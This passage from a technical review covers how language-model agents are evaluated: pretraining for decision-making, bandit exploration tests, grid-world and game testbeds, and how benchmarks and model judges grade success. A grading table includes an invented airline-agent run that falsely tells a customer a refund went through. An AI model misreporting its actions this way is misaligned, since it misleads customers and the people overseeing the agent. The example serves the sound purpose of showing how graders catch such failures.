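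In the last row, the researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained only the added layers. The resulting policy did much worse than one that started from random weights and trained fully. The weights from text were a good starting point for learning, but they couldn't support a good policy without further training. They also weren't enough for learning by trial and error. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used the same main network without demonstrations and solved none of a set of simpler household tasks. The researchers then let an agent explore, relabelled its failed attempts with goals it had reached by accident and trained it on those. That agent completed 46.7% of the familiar tasks in the simpler set.

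### Text pretraining for tasks that contain no text

If scrambled words work as well as English, pretraining on text might also help with tasks that involve no words at all. Researchers have tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and can't try out actions itself. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, describe how such problems can be turned into sequence prediction. Their main example is the Decision Transformer, which reads a trajectory in the form

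$$(\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots), \qquad \hat{R}_t = \sum_{i \ge t} r_i,$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the reward still to come. The network learns to predict each action from everything before it. To use the trained network, an operator sets $\hat{R}_1$ to a high value, and the network produces the kind of action that preceded high rewards in the data.

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a Decision Transformer first on Wikipedia and then on recordings of simulated robots that hop, walk or run. The robots' states and actions are lists of numbers. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, the network averaged 78.3 over nine datasets, against 74.7 for the same network without pretraining. GPT-2, which is 144 times larger, reached 80.1. A network with GPT-2's design but pretrained on images scored only 3.7.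 Pretraining on Wikipedia also cut the training time for the walking robot from more than three hours to 43 minutes.

This comparison was not a strict ablation, because Reid and colleagues took the score of 74.7 from an earlier paper and gave their network extra training objectives tied to language. These objectives probably explain little of the gain, since removing either one lowered the score by about a point on the hopping robot and by less on the others.

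Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, changed only the network's starting weights. On the hopping robot, GPT-2 scored 79.5 with pretrained weights and 67.7 with random ones. On the other two robots, the scores differed by no more than 0.2 points. Takagi then removed the history and gave the networks only the current step. On the hopping robot, the pretrained network scored 83.7, while the one with random weights scored about zero. Takagi suggests that text had given the pretrained network "context-like information" that could replace the missing history. But only one of the three robots showed the effect, and the analysis used a single random seed, a limitation that Takagi acknowledges.

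The strongest evidence against any explanation based on language comes from *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It compared the usual two groups, networks with no pretraining and networks pretrained on Wikipedia, with a third group pretrained on meaningless sequences from a 100-state Markov chain. Each token in these sequences depends only on the one before it, with transition probabilities drawn at random. Over 12 datasets with 20 seeds each, the average scores were 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 with Wikipedia and 73.6 with the Markov chain. Pretraining on the Markov chain also took only a quarter as many updates as pretraining on Wikipedia.

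Making the data more like language, by having each token depend on the previous five instead of the previous one, lowered the average to 71.8. The researchers also tried tokens drawn independently and uniformly at random from a set of 100, which can't teach a network anything about context, and report that pretraining on these still did better than pretraining on Wikipedia. Perhaps brief training itself puts the weights into a range from which further learning is easier, although the very poor scores after pretraining on images show that not every kind works. Takagi traces part of that failure to very large gradients.

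Comparing pretrained and random weights measures the effect of pretraining on text, which may include benefits that any next-token training would bring. The VirtualHome experiment has no group pretrained on something other than language, so it can't show how much of its 11.2 points depended on text. Its tasks, which involve recombining goals, are also very different from making a robot hop and may well draw more on what a model learns from language.

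### Attention to the latest input

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a specific mechanism in GPT-2's attention heads. An attention head is a part of the network that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. It scores a pair of tokens with embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$ (the vectors that represent them) by

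$$e_i A e_j^{\top},$$

where $A$ is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. In some heads, the entries on the diagonal of $A$ are positive and much larger than the rest. If the embeddings are random and centred on zero, a token's expected score with itself is then large, while its expected score with any other token is zero. Such a head concentrates on the latest input even if the inputs are robot states that GPT-2 never met in its training. This could explain how weights from text are useful for a task without text.

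Zhao and colleagues call these Markov heads. Three of the 12 heads they examined fitted the definition, and the same three still did after fine-tuning. In a smaller-scale ablation, they switched off one head at a time and found that the predicted action changed most when they removed a Markov head. They also prove that a limited number of small training steps can't turn a Markov head into an ordinary one.

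Concentrating on the latest input helps a hopping robot, whose current position and speed largely determine its next move, but it can hurt when an agent needs older information. Zhao and colleagues chose the navigation task PointMaze for this reason, and found that GPT-2's weights led to worse results there than training from scratch. Adding a component that learns how much to rely on each attention head closed much of the gap. The same pretrained weights can therefore help or hurt, depending on how much memory the task requires.

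### A larger model in a maze

The experiments above used networks of at most about 100 million parameters. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionLLM*, ran a similar test on a version of Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters. The task was Maze2D, in which the agent steers a ball to a target and receives a reward only near the end. They trained two copies on the same 130,000 trajectory segments, starting one from the published weights and the other from random weights. The pretrained copy earned higher returns and trained more stably. Lv and colleagues plot the two curves but don't give a number for the difference, and they ran this comparison on only one task.

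They also fed both networks a string of nonsense characters and compared the attention patterns. The pretrained network attended mostly to the last token, while the other spread its attention widely. Lv and colleagues consider this bias toward recent input an advantage for long tasks, whereas Zhao and colleagues attribute GPT-2's poor results in a maze to a similar bias.

Both could be right about their own experiments. In Maze2D each state includes the ball's position and velocity, so recent inputs may contain most of the information needed to choose the next move. The copy with random weights may also have been a weak baseline, because 130,000 segments is little data for training three billion parameters from scratch. In Reid and colleagues' experiments, networks without pretraining tended to do worse as they grew, while pretrained ones improved. Comparing a pretrained model with a large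 random one can therefore make pretraining look more valuable than a comparison with a small one would.

As in the VirtualHome work, the headline gain comes from a different comparison than the ablation. Lv and colleagues claim a 69.4-point advantage over a Decision Transformer, though the scores in their results table differ by 78.4 points. The advantage shrinks to 32.4 points when the Decision Transformer gets the same enlarged dataset, and it still mixes the effects of pretraining, architecture and size.

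The other comparisons varied the form of the input. When the three-billion-parameter model was given the maze as text and asked for an action, it scored −7.7, slightly worse than a random policy. Fine-tuning it on trajectories written out as text raised the score to 15.9, while the version that received the numbers through a separate encoder reached 142.3. The encoding hardly mattered in VirtualHome, where the words stood for discrete things such as forks and fridges, so continuous quantities seem to be much harder to learn from text.

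### From fine-tuned policies to prompted agents

All the successful policies in these experiments learned from recorded or self-collected trajectories of their task, but the airline's agent may start with only a prompt. It has to understand the refund rules from their wording, and it uses the model's ability to write text, which the GPT-2 policies in VirtualHome bypassed. Developers have usually also trained its model to follow instructions. The 11.2-point figure therefore can't be applied to such an agent.

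Repeating the ablation on a prompted agent would also reveal little, because a model with random weights and no further training would produce random tokens and complete no tasks. A more useful experiment would pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on text that includes step-by-step records of people doing their jobs and one on text without them. This would test the imitation theorem's assumption that models acquire their policies from such records. Each model would need its own pretraining run, which is very expensive for a large model. A cheaper option is to compare frozen, fine-tuned and from-scratch agents on the same tasks, as the testbed Agentick does.

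Even a clean result would not show how pretraining helps. "Useful starting weights" could mean weights of a convenient size, heads that attend to recent input, or representations of goals and plans. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* favours the last explanation. If the benefit comes mostly from attention to recent input, it should disappear in tasks that depend on something the agent saw long ago, such as an identity check that failed 50 messages earlier. If it comes from representations of goals and plans, it should persist in those tasks and be larger after pretraining on text than on a random Markov chain. The VirtualHome tasks would suit this test because pretraining made a clear difference there and the researchers have already measured what happens without it.

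## Controlled tests on small decision problems

Researchers can measure regret only where they know the best policy, so they also test agents on problems small enough to solve exactly. They can often trace a loss on these problems to a particular mistake, such as giving up on an option too early.

### Bandits and the greedy mistake

The most common small problem is the multi-armed bandit, whose name comes from slot machines. The agent has $K$ options, called arms, and each arm $a$ pays an unknown average reward $\mu_a$. In each of $T$ rounds the agent picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. *DORA Explorer* (2026) describes bandits as a minimal "unit test" for exploration, because there is only one state and the agent's choices never change it. If the best arm pays $\mu^*$ on average, regret is

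$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\right].$$

Suppose arm A pays €1 in 60% of rounds and arm B pays €1 in 40%. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always plays B has a regret of €20, and one that picks at random has a regret of €10.

A greedy agent tries each arm once and then always plays the arm with the best average so far. With probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, A gives no reward on its first try and B gives one. A's average is then zero, and B's average stays above zero because of its first reward. The agent therefore plays B forever and never gets evidence that A is better. This case alone adds $0.16 \times 0.2 = 0.032$ to the expected regret in every round, so total expected regret grows linearly.

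Good bandit algorithms go back to neglected arms. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) gives each arm the score

$$\hat{\mu}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the arm's average so far, $n_a$ the number of times the agent has tried it and $t$ the number of rounds played. In the unlucky case above, UCB also prefers B at first. But if B then fails twice, A's score is 1.67 and B's is 1.29, so UCB returns to A in the fifth round. Another algorithm, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average, draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw.

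He and colleagues describe an ideal predictor that acts on one situation drawn from its posterior. In a bandit problem, it would use Thompson sampling if its training data came from experts who knew the best arm. If real language models matched the theory, they should explore bandits well.

### Early results with GPT-4

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit with five arms, where one arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Some prompts included a hint to explore, some replaced the list of past rounds with each arm's average reward, and some let the model reason before it answered. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, and GPT-4 had ten runs per prompt.

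Reward was a poor guide at this scale. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4's median reward was higher than that of UCB or Thompson sampling. But in half of its runs, GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure. The same failure occurred in 2% of UCB's runs and 48% of the greedy algorithm's. An agent that has stopped playing the best arm can't discover its mistake, however long it continues. In a longer test of 500 rounds, more than 60% of GPT-4's runs ended in suffix failure, and its reward fell well below that of the standard algorithms.

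Some prompts produced the opposite fault. When GPT-4 had to give a probability for each arm instead of naming one, it chose the arms almost equally often until the end and made little use of what it had learned.

The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's results and a strong reminder to reason first. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it had suffix failures in 3%, compared with 12% for the same prompt without the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that summarising the history outside the model is important. However, the difference is about one run against five, which chance could produce. A summary is also easy to write for five arms, but in a real task the scaffold's builder would have to decide what to count.

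*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness in later tests, where models often committed early to worse arms unless the prompt told them to explore.

### Stating the right action and taking another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of such failures in three sizes of Gemma2, an open model from Google. Each model played 64 ten-armed bandits for 50 rounds each. When they reasoned before acting, the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried 65% of the arms on average, and the model with 2 billion tried 40%. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten rounds, then kept to the best arm they had found.

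The smallest model also tended to copy frequent actions. When Schmied and colleagues showed it histories in which one action appeared many times, it chose that action 96% of the time, even when the reward was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time.

They then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its reasoning identified the correct arm in 87% of cases. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time and took a greedy action 58% of the time. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.

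Schmied and colleagues count an action as greedy if it has the highest UCB score among the arms already tried, and as optimal if it has the highest score among all arms. The two are the same once the agent has tried every arm, so the greedy mistakes must have happened while some arms were still untried, when the model calculated that it should try a new arm but chose a familiar one. Another result supports this reading, as the largest model came close to UCB's regret when the scaffold made the agent try every arm once at the start.

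Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning also led to a 12-point increase in the share of arms that the smallest model tried, and it helped more when the model earned a bonus for trying new arms. Training on 32,000 recorded runs of UCB brought the model's regret close to UCB's own. Unlike the experts in the theory, which know the best arm, UCB had to explore to find it. This suggests that a model can learn to explore by imitation if its training data include exploration.

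### Misleading labels and reasoning models

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three newer models and found that the names of the arms can matter more than the rewards. The models chose among three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 on average. In the main comparison each arm always paid the same amount, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. A regret score of 0 means always choosing the best arm, and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, scored 0.15.

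With meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had about the same regret as UCB, while OLMo-3.1-32B had regret between 0.29 and 0.47. The researchers then labeled the worst arm "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest". Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task. OLMo's reached 1.00 in a clothing-recommendation task, meaning it chose the worst arm in almost every round. Gemini's was 0.27 or less with these labels, but rose to 0.56 when the misleading labels drew on general knowledge about clothes.

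Correct labels brought regret close to zero for Qwen and OLMo, well below UCB's, because the labels identified the best option and the models had no need to explore. Low regret in a bandit with meaningful names is therefore weak evidence that an agent explores well. Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when the rewards were negative. A standard algorithm treats −25 as a better reward than −50, but a language model apparently treats any negative number as a sign that something has gone wrong.

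*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that models also stick with an arm because of its position. When neither of two arms was clearly better, DeepSeek, Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1 nearly always began with the first one. With little randomness in their sampling, they switched arms after only 3% to 9% of losses. Staying with one arm loses little reward when both are equally good, but the models also rarely rechecked the other arm when one was better.

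Reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, might do better. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, using a task that separates gathering evidence from using it. The agent has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The agent presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the one it believes is biased. Pressing a button earns no reward, so only the final answer counts.

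An optimal agent answers correctly in 67.8% of games. Guiomar and colleagues split an agent's shortfall from this figure into two parts by calculating how often an ideal reasoner would succeed with the evidence the agent gathered. For example, if an agent succeeds in 55% of games and an ideal reasoner would succeed in 62% with the same evidence, the agent loses 5.8 percentage points through poor sampling and 7 through poor inference.

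Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by 10.9 points on average but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Several models that used extended reasoning drew conclusions at least as well as the 50 human participants. But every model was worse than the humans at choosing samples, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition. The models had room to reason before sampling, since the only one with reported token counts wrote more before each sample than before its final answer.

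The best way to sample in this task is greedy, which means to keep pressing the available button that currently looks most likely to be biased. GPT-5 without extended reasoning sampled almost independently of the evidence, so ordinary greediness doesn't explain these failures. Together, the bandit and button results suggest that models are worse at choosing what to find out than at drawing conclusions from what they already know. The airline agent, for example, could interpret the result of an identity check correctly but fail to run the check when it would be most useful.

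### Regret when the agent sees every outcome

Exploration is unnecessary if the agent learns after each round what every option would have paid. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, used this easier form of feedback in their main experiments but made the environment harder in another way, by letting the losses change over time. In round $t$, the agent gives a probability $\pi_t(a)$ for each action and then sees all the losses $\ell_t(a)$. Its regret is

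$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \pi_t(a)\,\ell_t(a) \;-\; \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a).$$

The comparison is with the best single action in hindsight. An agent that switches actions at the right moments can therefore have negative regret.

A finite experiment can't prove that regret grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the number of rounds, so Park and colleagues used two statistical checks. They tested whether the average regret per round fell more often than it rose, and they fitted a curve in which regret grows as $t^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ below 1 indicates sublinear growth. Over 500 rounds with randomly drawn losses, GPT-4o learned more slowly than two standard algorithms, with a $\beta$ of about 0.85 compared with 0.52 to 0.68. Multiplying the number of rounds by ten multiplies regret by about seven when $\beta$ is 0.85 and by about three when it is 0.52. Regret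 also grew sublinearly in most of the shorter tests, including repeated games between several models, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than the algorithms.

The failures occurred when losses were designed to punish predictable agents. The follow-the-leader rule, for example, always picks the action with the lowest total loss so far. If two actions have losses of 5 and 0 in the first round, then 0 and 10, then 10 and 0, and so on, the action with the lower total changes every round. After the first round, the rule therefore always picks the wrong action and loses 10 per round, while sticking with either action loses about 5 per round on average. GPT-4 avoided this mistake because it recognised the alternation. But when Park and colleagues added noise to a similar pattern, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo passed the checks for sublinear regret.

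Both models also failed when the experimenters assigned a loss of 10 to whichever of two actions the agent had given the higher probability. An agent that puts 90% on one action every time loses 9 per round on average, while the better fixed action loses at most 5. To do well, the agent must keep its probabilities close to an even split.

Follow-the-perturbed-leader solves this problem by adding random noise to the totals before picking the lowest. If two actions have total losses of 40 and 43, follow-the-leader always picks the one with 40. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 5 on each total, follow-the-perturbed-leader picks the other action about a third of the time. An opponent can no longer be sure of the choice, although an action with a much higher total is still almost never picked.

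Park and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can lead to the same behaviour. In one of their examples, the training text records how often a user clicked on different films, followed by a survey answer naming the user's favourite. The clicks are a noisy sign of the user's true preferences. A model that predicts the survey answer perfectly gives each film the probability that it is the favourite, given the clicks. If the preferences and the noise are normally distributed, sampling from these probabilities is equivalent to adding noise to the click totals and choosing the film with the highest result. As in the theory of He and colleagues, the randomness comes from the model's uncertainty about something hidden in the training data.

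To test this explanation, the researchers fitted a noisy-leader model to GPT-4's choices. The model predicted those choices well on the problems where regret grew sublinearly but not on those where GPT-4 failed, so the theory doesn't explain those failures.

Summaries of the history had a different effect here than in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bandit experiments. In one sequence that alternated before settling into a fixed pattern, GPT-4 had much higher regret when it received only the total losses than when it received the full list. Totals are enough when the arms never change, but they omit the order of events. Someone building a scaffold needs to know something about the environment to tell which form of history is better.

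### Agentick: 37 tasks in small grid worlds

Bandits leave out navigation, planning and memory. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) adds these in an environment simple enough for a program to solve. The testbed has 37 tasks on two-dimensional grids, such as finding keys to open doors or herding sheep into a pen. A generator creates new layouts at four levels of difficulty. Each agent plays the same 25 layouts per task and level, fixed by random seeds, a total of 3,700 episodes.

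The oracle-normalised score compares an agent with a random policy and with an oracle, a program written to solve the task:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent's return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{oracle's return} - \text{random policy's return}}.$$

If the random policy earns 0.1, the oracle 0.9 and the agent 0.34, then the score is $0.24/0.80 = 0.30$. The oracles aren't always perfect, particularly in tasks with random events, so an agent can score above 1.

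These are the scores of four agents, with the best in each column in bold:

| Agent | Navigation | Planning | Reasoning | Memory | Generalisation | Multi-agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | **0.568** | **0.557** | **0.445** | **0.413** | 0.350 | 0.348 | **0.447** |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.456 | 0.334 | 0.131 | 0.348 | **0.437** | 0.150 | 0.309 |
| PPO from scratch | 0.250 | 0.402 | 0.191 | 0.283 | 0.163 | **0.432** | 0.287 |
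| Qwen3.5-4B, not fine-tuned | 0.223 | 0.313 | 0.124 | 0.248 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.228 |

The fine-tuned model has only four billion parameters and learned from 250,000 examples of the oracles' actions. GPT-5 mini had no training on the tasks and did best at generalisation, which includes inferring a rule from a few demonstrations. PPO, which learned by trial and error from images of the grid, did best in tasks with other agents. It is uncertain whether GPT-5 mini or PPO ranks higher overall, because PPO's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.37. The overall score gives each category equal weight, so each of the three generalisation tasks counts three times as much as each of the nine planning tasks.

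The comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. The fine-tuned model had expert examples, PPO had two million practice steps for each task and level, and GPT-5 mini had neither. PPO also used a different network and form of input.

The scores of prompted models depended heavily on the scaffold. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 when it had to answer with an action immediately and 0.228 when the prompt asked for brief reasoning first. After fine-tuning, the two scaffolds gave nearly equal scores, so the model no longer needed to reason in writing to choose well.

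Both scaffolds show the model only the current observation, even in memory tasks such as repeating a sequence it saw earlier. The language models' memory scores therefore measure how well an agent can do without memory. PPO saw the last four frames, so it had a little more information.

The scaffolds also limited every reply to 100 tokens. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of five reasoning tasks at the hard level, and Berseth suggests that prompting alone can't produce the systematic search these tasks need. But 100 tokens leave little room for a search, and without a history the agent can't continue a search from one step to the next. All three are the cheaper models in their families, so the result is better evidence about small models in a restrictive scaffold than about prompting in general.

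### ARC-AGI-3 and game suites

Other testbeds use games that developers made for people or for earlier reinforcement learning systems. BALROG (2024) presents six existing environments to language models as text or images. These include BabyAI and NetHack, a long dungeon game whose layout changes with every game. Berseth notes that even the leading models of the time struggled with BALROG's longer games, but criticises the suite for not separating the abilities an agent needs.

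ARC-AGI-3 has 135 turn-based grid environments, and an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that the leading AI models scored below 1% when the benchmark was released. A revision the following month gave the best score as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the prompt.

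Both runs used Astra, so the 37-point gap can't come from a better model. Astra could solve most of the environments it had failed under the Standard scaffold when it received its history in a more suitable form. Researchers comparing models should use the 62.7% score, because a common scaffold prevents one company's engineering from being mistaken for a difference between models. A company deciding whether to buy the complete system would find the 99.9% score more informative, if the product includes the same features.

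A common scaffold can also favor some models over others, because developers may train a model to work with a particular way of storing and shortening its history, and the model may then do worse without it. To find out how much of a score comes from the scaffold, a tester would need to run several models with several scaffolds, as Agentick does on a small scale with its Qwen models.

### How far small problems predict real tasks

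Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that an agent must be able to solve bandits before it can solve harder reinforcement learning problems. This makes sense for an agent that starts with no relevant knowledge, but the airline agent already knows a lot about refunds from pretraining, and its tool names usually describe what the tools do. In Austin and colleagues' experiment, helpful labels reduced regret almost to zero, so an agent that explores badly may still serve most customers well.

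The agent would do badly when its expectations were wrong. Suppose the airline has two lookup tools called "current_bookings" and "old_bookings", and after a software change only the second returns complete records. An agent that trusts the names may keep using the first, as OLMo did with the arm labelled "Highest". It is even less likely to correct itself here than in a bandit, because it gets no numerical reward after each lookup.

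Good results on small problems may also not carry over to more realistic tasks. GPT-4 kept its regret low on many problems where it saw the loss of every action, but the airline agent never finds out what would have happened if it had refused a refund. An agent that plays a grid game perfectly has clear rules and a fixed set of moves, but it can't count on either in a long exchange with an upset customer.

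None of these studies measured whether agents with lower regret in bandits also do better at realistic work. A researcher could check this by running twenty or more agents on both kinds of task with the same scaffolds. If bandit regret predicted success at work only because stronger models do better at both, it would add little to a general capability score. It would be more useful if it predicted particular failures, such as an agent that keeps using a broken tool when a working one is available.

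## Benchmarks built from realistic tasks, and how to choose one

Bandits and grid games leave out most of what the airline needs to know, such as whether its agent can complete a refund from the first message to the payment. To answer questions like this, researchers build benchmarks from tasks people do in their jobs. These benchmarks report success rates, whose meaning depends on how each benchmark measures success.

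### How four benchmarks decide success

Every benchmark has a source of tasks, an environment, a set of tools, a limit on the length of a run, a grader and a score. In SWE-bench Verified, the tasks are 500 issues (bug reports and similar requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The environment is an isolated copy of the project as it was before anyone fixed the issue.

An agent's tools depend on the scaffold. In the original SWE-bench, the model received the relevant code in its prompt and wrote a fix in one go (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*). Later scaffolds added a terminal so that agents could search and edit files. Whoever runs the benchmark also limits the steps, tokens or time, so an agent that needs 60 steps to finish a task fails if the limit is 50.

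The grader is a set of unit tests, short programs that check how code behaves. Some tests fail on the old code and must pass after the fix, while others already passed and must still pass. The score is the share of issues for which the agent's fix passes every test. Unit tests accept any fix that works, but they check only the behaviour their writers thought of. Yehudai and colleagues note that follow-up studies of the original SWE-bench found tests that were too specific or unrelated to the issue.

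τ-bench is closer to the airline's situation, because one of its domains is airline customer service. The agent uses tools to read and change a database while it talks to a customer played by a language model. As described earlier, the grader checks the final database and the agent's messages. The database comparison is exact, but the simulated customer can make mistakes of its own, such as giving the wrong booking number. A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too, so the agent has to guide someone else's actions as well as choose its own.

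Using a language model to simulate the database as well would be risky. Some developers replace the environment's software with a model, mainly to train agents more cheaply. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models can do this. It gave each model the current state, a tool call and the tool's code, and compared the predicted new state with the real one. DeepSeek-V3.2 was always right when nothing should change, but its accuracy fell to 22% when one or two entries changed, 8.5% with three to six changes and 4% with seven or more.

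In the group with one or two changes, the model's message to the agent was correct 80% of the time, so in at least 58% of cases the agent would have received the right message while the simulated records were wrong. Strict matching may explain some of the errors, because no model can predict an entry such as the exact time on the computer's clock. The models also ran without extended reasoning. Even so, a benchmark that grades final states should keep those states in real software.

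OSWorld tests ordinary desktop work with 369 tasks in virtual machines (computers simulated in software). A configuration file prepares each task, for example by opening a document. The agent sees screenshots and a text description of the items on the screen, and it can use the mouse and keyboard freely. At the end, a script inspects the machine, for example to check whether a file has the right contents. WebArena applies the same idea to working copies of websites. These checks allow the agent to reach the goal in any way, but somebody has to write one for each task. They also miss damage elsewhere on the machine unless the script looks for it.

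Some good answers don't change a database, so the grader has to judge the text itself, as when a customer asks which of three fares suits a family whose plans may change. REAL, which Zhu and colleagues include in their survey, has replicas of eleven websites. It uses scripts to check changes to a site, and a language model with a rubric, or written list of criteria, to grade open-ended searches for information. A language model can grade answers worded in ways a script doesn't cover, but it can also misjudge a clear case.

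### End states, milestones and whole trajectories

A grader can look at the end state, at milestones along the way or at the whole trajectory. Mohammadi and colleagues list several measures of the last two kinds. Progress rate gives partial credit for how far an agent advanced toward its goal. Node F1 compares the tools an agent called with a reference list, and Edge F1 compares which call followed which. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference that the agent matched:

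$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The table applies these measures to four invented runs of the airline agent. In the reference run, the agent looks up the booking, checks the customer's identity, issues the refund and sends a truthful message. Each step counts as one milestone.

| Run | End state | Milestones | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up, check, refund, message | Correct | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
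| Check, look up, refund, message | Correct | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Look up, refund, message | Correct | 3 of 4 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Look up, check, false message that the refund went through | Wrong | 2 of 4 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The second run only swaps two harmless steps, yet it has the lowest Edge F1. The third run skips the identity check and scores the same on both trajectory measures as the fourth, which never pays the customer. Similarity to a reference run is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent decides. It is more useful in benchmarks where the order of steps is essential, or for finding where runs start to go wrong.

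Milestones separate these cases better, but their averages can mislead. An agent that completes three quarters of every task has a progress rate of 75%, as does an agent that fully completes three quarters of the tasks and makes no progress on the rest, but the first agent never finishes a refund. Grading the end state and the required steps, as in the refund task described earlier, is usually better for deciding whether to deploy an agent. Progress rates are more useful during development, when most runs fail and a success rate near zero would hide improvement.

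### How often model judges and automated pipelines err

Developers often use model judges without measuring their errors. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared one such judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with three human experts. The model and the experts judged pairs of evaluation designs, each with a plan and code for testing an agent. One design in each pair came from the researchers' own system, EvalAgent, and the other from a coding assistant without EvalAgent's guidance.

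The judge picked the same overall winner as the human majority in 39 of 40 cases, but it agreed on only 75% of the 200 judgments behind those results (five criteria per case). Agreement was 97.5% on whether the metrics were relevant but 50% on the quality of the plan, where the verdict could be a win for either side or a tie.

The 75% agreement rate may overstate how well the judge performed. The experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons, a figure consistent with a count over the 200 separate judgments. If it was calculated that way, a program that always answered "EvalAgent" would have agreed with the experts more often than the model did. The near-perfect agreement on overall winners may also be largely due to a difference in quality between the designs. A harder and more useful test would pair designs of similar quality. The study also does not show how well a judge would grade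 an agent's conversations with customers, which is a different task.

Automating the whole evaluation is harder still. Zhou and colleagues asked coding assistants to write evaluations for 20 agents and counted an evaluation as usable if it ran and gave meaningful results the first time. An evaluation failed if it gave the same score whatever the agent did or used made-up data. The baseline produced a usable evaluation in 17.5% of cases. EvalAgent, which supplies instructions, templates and current software documentation, raised this to 65%. Some assistants wrote a sensible rubric in their plan but implemented it by counting keywords, a problem that a developer who read only the plan would miss.

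### The time horizon

An agent that succeeds on 60% of one benchmark may be weaker than an agent that succeeds on 40% of a harder one. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts tasks on a common scale based on how long a skilled person needs to complete them. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

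To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it with the same instructions as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For some tasks, METR relies on estimates instead. Leaving out failed attempts could make a hard task look too short, because the slowest people may be the ones who gave up. But contractors know less about a project than someone who works on it every day, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than that person would need.

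Each agent then gets six runs per task. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the task's length $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(h_{50}/t)}}.$$

The 50% time horizon $h_{50}$ is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls each time the length doubles. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster.

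Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. From 27 to 289 minutes there are $\log_2(289/27) \approx 3.42$ doublings. At 80% success, the exponent must equal $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the slope is

$$\beta \approx \frac{1.39}{3.42} \approx 0.41.$$

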